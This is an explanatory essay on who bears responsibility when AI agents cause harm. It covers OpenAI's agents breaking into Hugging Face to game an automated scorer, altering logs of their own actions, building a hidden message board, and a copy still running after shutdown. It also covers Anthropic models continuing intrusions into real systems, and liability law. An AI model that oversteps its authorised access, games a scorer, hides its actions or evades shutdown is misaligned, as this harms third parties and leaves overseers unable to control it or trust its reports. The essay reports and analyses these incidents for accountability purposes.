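Experts disagreed about the word "rogue" within two days of OpenAI's announcement. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought it fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

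NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. The social scientist Hannes Cools said that describing an agent as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the event showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen when a language model is used for hacking. But very autonomous agents can still have careless supervisors, and Shea-Blymyer also compared OpenAI to someone who tells a student to do bad things, locks the room and leaves for the weekend.

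Later evidence favours Hobbhahn over Woodward on whether the agents did as OpenAI asked. OpenAI quotes one agent's written reasoning that the task was to attack the "exploit target, not external HF". Such reasoning may not reveal why a model acts, but this passage suggests that the task didn't obviously include Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to study part of the incident, told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting them. According to OpenAI, its scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to get around.

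However, OpenAI's August report omitted the exact prompt, as Forlini points out. Outsiders therefore can't fully settle what OpenAI told the agents to do.

### Three "civilizations"

Three days after OpenAI's post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a much more dramatic version, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). The agents had turned an internal software service into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Patel describes three secret AI "civilizations" that arose one after another inside OpenAI. He calls one agent the Philip of Macedon of its civilization and another its Alexander, and he describes the agents who found the message board as "giddy with excitement".

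Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who argues that AI will never be conscious, called the essay "dangerously misleading". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Seth worried that it could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and lead them to conclude that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini thought the essay directed attention to the wrong problem and that people should look instead at the race between AI companies, in which security work conflicts with the strongest incentive.

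Patel replied that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without" the concepts of intention, motivation and collaboration. This is close to List's argument for attributing goals to AI systems. It is a decent defence of saying that the agents planned and cooperated, but it doesn't do much to justify the word "giddy", since we can predict the agents' behaviour just as well without supposing that they enjoyed it. The agents did write excited messages, but an actor playing a part might do the same without feeling excited.

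The word "civilization" can also obscure the role of OpenAI's staff. In Patel's account, the first civilization ends because OpenAI repairs the software service and accidentally wipes the message board. The second begins after OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents on a new test. Both events resulted partly from decisions by OpenAI's staff, but a reader absorbed in the story could miss that somebody chose to go ahead with the test.

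Still, Patel criticises OpenAI in the essay, calling AI training "kinda sloppy" and suggesting that the company got lazy with its scorer. A writer can evidently describe agents as if they were people and also criticise the company that made them.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke defends this combination in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026). He argues that treating agents as humanlike predicts their behaviour better than treating them as ordinary programs, and that people who did so would be less surprised that some agents gave orders, some followed them and some refused. He adds that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without first showing that the interns were mindless.

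The intern comparison is logically sound, and it fits Joo's second experiment, in which people blamed an AI with hobbies more without blaming its company any less. But an intern can bear a share of the blame, while blame placed on an AI agent may later shift to someone else.

Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found no pattern of AI companies favouring humanlike language and their critics rejecting it, as one might expect if the language were simply a corporate excuse. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Henry Shevlin warned of the dangers of "insufficient anthropomorphism", while the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing". At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, maintained that the technology is a tool, while a researcher known online as Roon thought it more useful to picture "guys living in computers". This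 doesn't show that the language is harmless, because people can excuse a company without meaning to.

### "Radical intentionalism"

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026), Salvaggio accepts that asking what a model is trying to do can be useful, but criticises people who treat Dennett's intentional stance as the only explanation worth having. These "radical intentionalists" say that nobody can now predict a system's behaviour from its designers' decisions. Salvaggio finds this a strange position for designers to take.

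Salvaggio thinks the AI industry benefits because accountability shifts from the machine's design to the machine itself, and because governments that step in regulate the product rather than the company. The second claim has some support. The Week reports that US House members responded to the hack with a bill to let the government shut down rogue AI models. Such a power could be useful in an emergency, but it would apply only after a company had lost control.

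The first claim is less convincing as a description of OpenAI's August post, though it fits the July headlines better. A radical intentionalist would have explained the break-in only by what the agents wanted. OpenAI also described the training, the impossible tasks and the missing monitors, which are all matters of design.

Salvaggio also criticises people who use only the design stance. They may treat a language model as completely predictable, or assume that anyone who talks about its aims has been fooled. Salvaggio writes that designers don't control every output, but they do set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the model may act. That is a sensible basis for holding a company accountable, even if nobody foresaw this attack.

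### Nine weeks of warnings

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) made the fullest case against the word "rogue" in November, in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that starting an investigation with the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself, because focusing on why the agents acted as they did makes the incident look new and mysterious, and it becomes easier to say that no one could have prevented it. They would start with the company's decisions instead, and they use the term "AI model hazards" for ordinary failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable.

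Most of their evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The table shows what OpenAI could have noticed at each stage and how it responded.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment | Staff advised that the test could continue |
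| July 5 | An alert revealed that agents had administrator control of an internal service | Made partial fixes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Shut down the research models on July 23, but found one copy still running on July 29 |

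Given this record, it is hard to call the break-in a complete surprise. The decision to resume on July 7 matters most, because the agents entered Hugging Face's systems within days. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert apparently didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. That may partly excuse those leaders, but it doesn't excuse the company, which is responsible for getting warnings from one team to another.

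Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that these agents "could not be controlled". This is true in that OpenAI could have stopped the tests, but controlling the agents while the tests continued was harder. OpenAI rebuilt the software service, and by July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. OpenAI also had difficulty finding every running copy, which suggests that a company may not always be able to stop its agents quickly.

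The independent investigation covered less than the table does. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to July 13. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR and Redwood's report didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Outsiders therefore studied the agents' behaviour in detail, but much of what the public knows about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI itself. This reliance on the company's own account is more concerning than the word "rogue", and using a different word wouldn't fix it.

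Nguyen and colleagues also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings alone don't establish the company's reasons. But people who know how decisions were made are valuable witnesses, especially when most of the record comes from their employer.

### What a list of management failures leaves out

People created the conditions for the attack on Hugging Face, but no one at OpenAI decided to carry it out. The company had set the agents' goal but hadn't intended the actions they took to pursue it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". To prevent a repeat, somebody has to find out why the agents took those actions.

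OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task didn't cover unauthorised harm to a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Someone who inspected only the barriers around the test environment would have missed this weakness, which could matter again wherever agents exchange messages.

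Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Poor isolation made the attack possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents that could all read the board acted differently.

The fixes also differ. Better isolation and monitoring make it harder for an agent to do damage and easier for staff to stop it. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to teach them not to rely on unauthorised instructions. The company needs both because a model that learned to cheat will try to exploit any remaining gap, and even a well-trained model may sometimes fail.

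In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, describes the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

That change doesn't clear OpenAI of blame, although a critic could see it as a way of shifting blame from the company's engineers to its models. A "rogue" model has broken away from somebody's authority, whereas a "misaligned" one is a model its developer failed to train to behave as intended. OpenAI is as responsible for how it trains its models as for where it tests them, so the word "misaligned" helps the company only if readers forget that it trained the models.

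Some commentators had the opposite complaint, that OpenAI made the incident sound too ordinary. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company treated its problem as mostly prosaic. He also noted that its report contained almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. Publishing both would have helped people on both sides of the argument about language.

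In one later test, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. The models did have a tendency to attack, but its strength depended heavily on how people chose to run them.

### Two explanations of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had trouble similar to OpenAI's with its Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

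One explanation for the break-ins is that people set up the tests badly. Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Both explanations can be true of the same break-in. A reckless model could have harmed only a simulation if the testers had set up the tests correctly, and the faulty setup might have done no harm if the models had stopped when the evidence mounted.

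Suppose a security firm tells an employee to break into an empty building it has rented for practice, but gives the wrong address. The employee has a good excuse for breaking in, but a much weaker one for continuing after finding a family's dinner on the table. The firm is at fault for the wrong address whatever the employee does next. In Claude's case, Anthropic is also responsible for how the model learned to respond to such evidence, because it trained the model.

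Calling a model reckless could still lead some readers to blame the model, as people blamed Kneer and Stuart's more sophisticated robots. But Anthropic's finding counts against its own product, and the company could more easily have blamed only a configuration error. Anthropic reported no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had worked to alter the logs of their own actions.

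### Whom the officials pursued

Nguyen and colleagues complain that much of the public language around the official inquiries also refers to rogue agents. Yet the inquiries concern companies. The table gives the latest known step in each inquiry.

| Authority | Target | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee | OpenAI | Investigation open on November 3 |
| Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation open on November 3 |
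| California's attorney general | OpenAI | Served an investigative subpoena; investigation open on November 3 |
| Alabama's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Issued a subpoena to the company in August; investigation open on November 3 |
| Montana's attorney general | OpenAI | Investigation open on November 3 |
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI | Filed a motion for a temporary injunction; matter open on November 3 |
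| European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned in early December to open formal investigations |

The American entries come from Nguyen and colleagues' list, except for the Alabama subpoena, which CyberScoop reports. CyberScoop also reports that 15 state attorneys general called on OpenAI in an August letter to release more details. Alabama and Montana announced their investigations as responses to a "data breach", a term officials also use when no AI is involved. They thus treated the incident much as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

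By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

The "rogue" label did not stop officials from pursuing the companies. This fits Carro and Lagnado's finding that people blame a careless developer heavily when they know what it did wrong, since by late August OpenAI had published much about its own mistakes. The label may even have helped attract attention. Josh Hawley, the Senate subcommittee's chairman, announced an investigation into both the hacking and the "existential risk" of OpenAI's products, and an ordinary password leak would be very unlikely to have prompted questions about existential risk.

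But there is no comparison case in which newspapers described the same attack without the word "rogue". Language could also affect an inquiry after it has begun, by influencing which documents officials request and whether they interview managers or only study transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues' warning is mainly about that stage, so the fact that inquiries were opened doesn't refute it. An open investigation also doesn't mean that anyone will be penalised, and whether "the AI did it" could work as a legal defence is a separate question.

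OpenAI has already faced some consequences. It paused part of its training, moved staff to safety and security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the attack's details to be released so others could study them. OpenAI did publish a detailed report, though it chose what to include.

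### The Medicare portal

Australia's government couldn't investigate at first because it didn't know about the breach. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules for AI. The rules would respond to the companies' conduct, but they would mostly govern future incidents and wouldn't by themselves hold OpenAI accountable for this one.

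The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of delaying such disclosures. In *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to a September 25 statement in which the company called attacks "interactions". According to the accompanying report, OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" whose websites or services its models might have affected.

"Interactions" doesn't suggest that the agents have minds, but it hides more than "rogue" does, because readers can't tell from it that something went wrong. For about three months, Australian officials had no description of the Medicare breach at all, so they could not ask OpenAI to explain it.

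## Can a company defend itself in law by saying the AI did it?

A company usually can't escape liability just by showing that its AI system acted on its own, but it can argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. To assess those arguments, a court will look at what the company itself knew and did.

An AI system can't be a defendant because it is not a legal person. The accounting firm is a legal person, even though it has no body or mind, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The AI agent that deleted the firm's client records owns nothing, so ordering it to pay compensation would be useless. The clients have to sue a person or a company, and they have three main ways to connect that defendant to the deletion.

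### Negligence, defective products and employers

Anyone suing for negligence must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A breach is conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill discussed below.

The clients could bring negligence claims against the firm and the vendor without anyone having to decide what the agent intended. Their case against the firm would be strong, because it let software with a delete command work on the only copy of their records. Their case against the vendor would be harder, because the vendor dealt with the firm, not with them, and would argue that any competent accountant keeps backups. The clients could reply that the danger of leaving out a backup check was foreseeable.

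Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a backup check looks like a cheap alternative. But American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, to which strict liability (liability without proof of fault) generally didn't apply. Gervais and Nay (2026) report in *The Phantom Agent* that courts are moving away from this view. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. In an early ruling, a federal court in Florida let claims about the chatbot's design go ahead, without deciding whether the company was liable. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so the accounting firm's clients could have difficulty if a court treated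 their lost records as a purely financial loss.

Under vicarious liability, employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a clerk had carelessly deleted the archive while tidying the server, the firm would have to compensate the clients. But the AI agent isn't an employee and has no legal duties to breach. To apply this rule, a court would have to treat the deletion as if an employee had done it, and decide whether the "employer" was the firm that gave the order or the vendor that supplied the agent.

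An employer can avoid vicarious liability if the employee was acting outside the scope of the job. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would try the same argument. It would fail for the clean-up agent, because freeing disk space was its job. OpenAI might have more success with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since at least one of them had written that its target was not the real company. Calling an AI "rogue" could therefore help a company in court, even though it didn't prevent an investigation.

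### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Air Canada came close to blaming its AI system in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused to pay, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

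Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, in which a company carelessly gives a customer inaccurate information and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason a customer should have to check one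 part of the site against another.

The line about a separate legal entity is Rivers's paraphrase, though it has become famous as the airline's own claim. A news report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), for example, attributes it to Air Canada. The airline's actual argument was stranger, because it would also have covered human call-centre staff. The case is therefore poor evidence that companies claim their chatbots have minds of their own.

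Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Of this, $650.88 was the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the $979.48 the flights would have cost with the discount. The rest was interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. An employee represented the airline, which didn't produce the contract terms it was relying on. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that there was apparently no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. A better-prepared company could have described how it tested the chatbot, or blamed a supplier. Rivers's comparison with an ordinary web page works best for wrong information. It applies less clearly to an AI agent that chooses and carries out its own actions, though a court could say the clean-up agent was just part of the firm's computer system.

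### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, the law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the case of the deleted records, the ban would cover the vendor, the firm and any contractor who had customised the agent.

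Defendants can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The table shows what this would mean for the vendor.

| The vendor's argument | Can it use this in California? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the archive by itself, so the vendor isn't to blame | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete a folder like this | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
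| The disk had already failed, so the records were lost anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| The firm should have kept a backup | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

The first two arguments are uncomfortably close, because a lawyer who can't say "it acted autonomously" can say "we couldn't have known it would do that". Earlier in the bill's history, the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that the bill would block the claim that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, then objected that defendants might not be able to present any evidence about the AI system. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available.

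But a company that argues it couldn't have foreseen the harm risks questions about test results, earlier accidents and ignored warnings. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California and OpenAI argued that it didn't foresee the break-in, Hugging Face could point to the alerts that OpenAI's staff had received since May.

The ban probably changes the outcome of few cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and stressed that plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case. The Assembly committee called the defence theoretical, although the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it. A plaintiff who had to prove carelessness before the ban still has to, so TechNet was wrong to fear that the bill would create strict liability.

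The ban could matter more for what jurors hear. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, about a third of the mock jurors gave an AI system some of the fault when they had the option. A company's lawyer can't ask jurors in California to do that. However, the statute doesn't stop a witness from saying that the agent "decided" to delete the archive.

### Which company pays?

Companies that can't blame the AI system can still blame each other. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a job. If a person sues for unlawful discrimination, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer, which made the technology, and how much with the deployer, which used it.

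Suppose an employer's screening software unlawfully rejects older applicants, and a court sets the damages at $100,000. If the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. But a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the developer had sold the software for sorting invoices and the employer used it on job applications, only the employer would be liable.

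Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But a developer that met the act's documentation duties can still use a contract to protect itself against uses it never intended. The act also states that using automated technology in such a decision is no defence to any liability under state or federal law, and it assigns no share of the fault to the software itself.

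A victim may still not receive the full amount owed. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all of it from any one of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. Colorado's act doesn't create this kind of liability, so unless some existing law does, an applicant owed $30,000 by a bankrupt developer might never get it. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model state bill, a template for legislators, that would allow joint and several liability for harm by the most advanced AI models and treat their developers as manufacturers. Another of its model bills would make those developers strictly liable and cancel contracts that pass the cost on to others.

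Colorado's rule applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the rule. The new act replaces a broader 2024 law that required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The new act wouldn't help the accounting firm's clients, because deleting a folder isn't a decision about a person.

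The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult, a court can presume either one once the person has shown that it is likely.

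The accounting firm could not rely on this, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers lost data only if nobody used them for professional purposes. An individual would have a better claim if an AI agent deleted their family photographs. The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability, which would have presumed causation in some cases, but the European Commission withdrew it.

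In the US Congress, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In early December the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Another draft bill, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, would define an AI system as a "covered product" for liability purposes, bringing American law closer to the European directive.

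### When the law needs someone to have intended it

Some lawsuits can succeed only if somebody had a particular state of mind. Fraud, for instance, generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Suppose the vendor also uses an AI sales agent, which tells the accounting firm that the clean-up software always checks for backups. The agent had just retrieved the product manual, which lists no such check. No human at the vendor knew what the agent had told the firm. If only human knowledge counts, the firm can't prove fraud, although it could still sue for negligence.

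Gervais and Nay would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional in cases like this, without making the AI system a legal person. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a human reviewing them at the time. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing their employees' states of mind to them.

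The proposal depends on a distinction between status and attribution. Status is about whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution is about who the law should treat as having done what the system did. If a court attributes the sales agent's false assurance to the vendor, the vendor pays, and the agent gains no rights or duties.

Gervais and Nay list five factors that should make a court more willing to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The table applies them to the clean-up agent.

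| Factor | The clean-up agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | It chose the archive without asking anyone |
| Goal persistence | This would count if it had tried other ways of freeing space when its first command failed |
| Inducement of reliance | This would count if the vendor designed its confident statements to win users' trust |
| Opacity | Nobody can establish why the language model picked that folder |
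| Deployment context | An accounting firm's server is sensitive, but a hospital's would justify a lower threshold |

Under the opacity factor, Gervais and Nay would let a court draw conclusions against a company that deployed a system and can't explain what it did. This is the most surprising factor, because people usually worry that opaque systems will help companies avoid liability. The rule would give the vendor a reason to keep good logs.

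The paper also reports two experiments intended to show that AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials, it often changed its method but never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions, apparently as bargaining tactics.

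The negotiation result is useful because a company that knows its agents may bluff will find it harder to call a false statement unforeseeable. But Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code set up and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. A court would also want evidence about the particular system in the case.

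Gervais and Nay don't extend the idea to criminal guilt. They would ask whether the people who deployed a machine knowingly ignored a serious risk, rather than attribute a guilty mind to the machine. Someone who deliberately avoided testing a dangerous system could count as having known about the danger.

### Is this personhood under another name?

Gervais and Nay consider the objection that a system whose intentions count in court is already a kind of legal person. They reply that courts attribute intention for one legal question at a time, so conduct that counts as intentional in a contract dispute need not count in a criminal trial, whereas a legal person has a full set of rights and duties. A human or a company also still has to pay when intention is attributed to a system. This is a good answer, since the sales agent in the example could neither sue nor be sued.

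Courts do not seem to need to establish the machine's intent. Gervais and Nay cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions. The law can deal with such agents by holding people to a standard of reasonable behaviour. Gervais and Nay's own comparison with animals supports this, since the owner of a dog known to be dangerous has to pay when it bites someone, whatever the dog intended. Calling the deletion of the records intentional would likewise add nothing to the negligence and product liability cases.

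Gervais and Nay's approach would add something in fraud cases, but it would also expose companies to harsher treatment, because courts allow fewer defences for intentional wrongs than for careless ones and sometimes award punitive damages. A vendor that had tested its sales agent carefully could face such damages over a false sentence that no human wrote or knew about. Gervais and Nay could reply that employers already answer for dishonest salespeople, but in those cases the salesperson knew the truth. Their approach is more convincing as a way to compensate the accounting firm than as a reason to punish the vendor.

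### Making the AI system a legal person

Others would go further and give AI systems some form of legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons". An AI system with this status could hold insurance or a compensation fund, and victims could sue it directly. The idea is most attractive when every human was careful and perhaps no one is morally responsible for the harm, because the victim could still sue the system.

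If an AI system were made a legal person, the money to compensate anyone it harmed would still have to come from people or companies. A law could make them pay into an insurance scheme without creating a new kind of person. Gervais and Nay prefer this, and warn that personhood could help the people who keep meaningful control of a system shift blame onto it. List proposes that the law require financial backing for electronic persons. Without that requirement, a developer could let an electronic person with very little money face the lawsuits in its place.

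Waltermann (2021) argues in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that holding an AI system responsible need not excuse people. Law is a human construction, she says, so legislators can make an AI system legally responsible whether or not it is a "real" agent, and can hold its developer or user responsible at the same time. She points to a gap in German contract law, under which the other party bears the loss if a software agent causes a breach and its operator can show that they broke no obligation themselves.

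Waltermann is right that shared responsibility is possible, and employers and employees already share it. But making the operator liable for the software's actions could also close the gap she describes. Holding the software responsible as well would help the other party only if the software had money that the operator didn't.

According to Gervais and Nay, the legal scholars Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger see legal personhood as just a bundle of legal rules, and so think people should argue about the rules rather than the label. A law that let an AI system hold insurance would raise few worries, but one that gave it a right to free speech or to own a company would raise many. Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to hold AI systems themselves criminally liable is much harder to defend, because a fine or a prison sentence would not punish software.

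The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with things such as animals and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid anyone to marry one. Denying personhood prevents a company from naming its AI system as the proper defendant, but it doesn't settle which human or company should pay.

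An AI system may still have some access to legal personhood through a company. Gervais and Nay write that under the law of several states, an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person even though the system isn't, so somebody the system harms can sue the company. But the company's owners are generally not liable for its debts. If the accounting firm had rented its agent from a company like this that had no money, the firm could win its case and still recover nothing.

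## Which changes in wording, design and reporting keep people accountable?

Saying what the people behind an AI system did probably does more for accountability than avoiding words such as "decided". There is little evidence that wording alone changes whom people hold responsible, and even less that chatbot design does. Good incident reports would help more, but they depend on records that companies may not keep or share.

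### An AI doctor, described in two ways

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) is the most direct test of wording. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the grammatical subject performing the actions, while the other described it as an instrument. Petersen and Almor illustrate the contrast with two sentences about a cancer scanner, "Scan AI saved many lives" and "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI".

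The 122 students in the final sample rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. They gave the company 70 on average, the AI 49 and the patients 43, and these averages did not differ between the two versions. But averages describe the ratings poorly because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model suited to such data and adjusted for each student's experience with AI.

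Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when it was the grammatical subject, while those with more experience did not (p = 0.032). Students also held the company less responsible with that wording (p = 0.036), and Petersen and Almor report that this effect was stronger among the more experienced.

The second finding would be very important if it held up. Joo's participants blamed an AI more when it was described as having hobbies, but they were no more lenient towards its company. In this study, a change of grammar seems to have helped the company, even among people who didn't blame the software.

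However, the published statistics fit that description badly. The effect of wording on the company's rating and the change in that effect with experience have opposite signs, which normally means that the effect shrank or reversed as experience rose. A reversal would also explain why the averages came out the same. Hardly any of these students had much experience. Their average self-rating was 20 out of 100, and the most common answer was 0. The study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

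An older result, which another team later replicated, is more reliable. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a Mrs. Smith, who sets fire to a tablecloth while reaching for a napkin. People blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than that "the candle toppled". So leaving a person out of the sentence can reduce how much readers blame that person, even when nobody thinks the candle has a mind.

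### The Associated Press guidance

Many journalists follow the Associated Press Stylebook on usage. Its May 2026 edition added an entry on "AI agent" that advises writers to explain what the technology is being used for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). On September 23, the Stylebook's account on X posted, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," and told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics.

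Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* that the post annoyed people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime in emotional terms, and that people often use mental words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the guidance was false because AI systems "clearly think and understand".

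Shevlin's point is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on what AI systems are like. A reporter who writes that an agent "wanted" disk space may only be taking Dennett's intentional stance. But all three critics work for companies that might benefit if readers looked at the machine before the people responsible for it.

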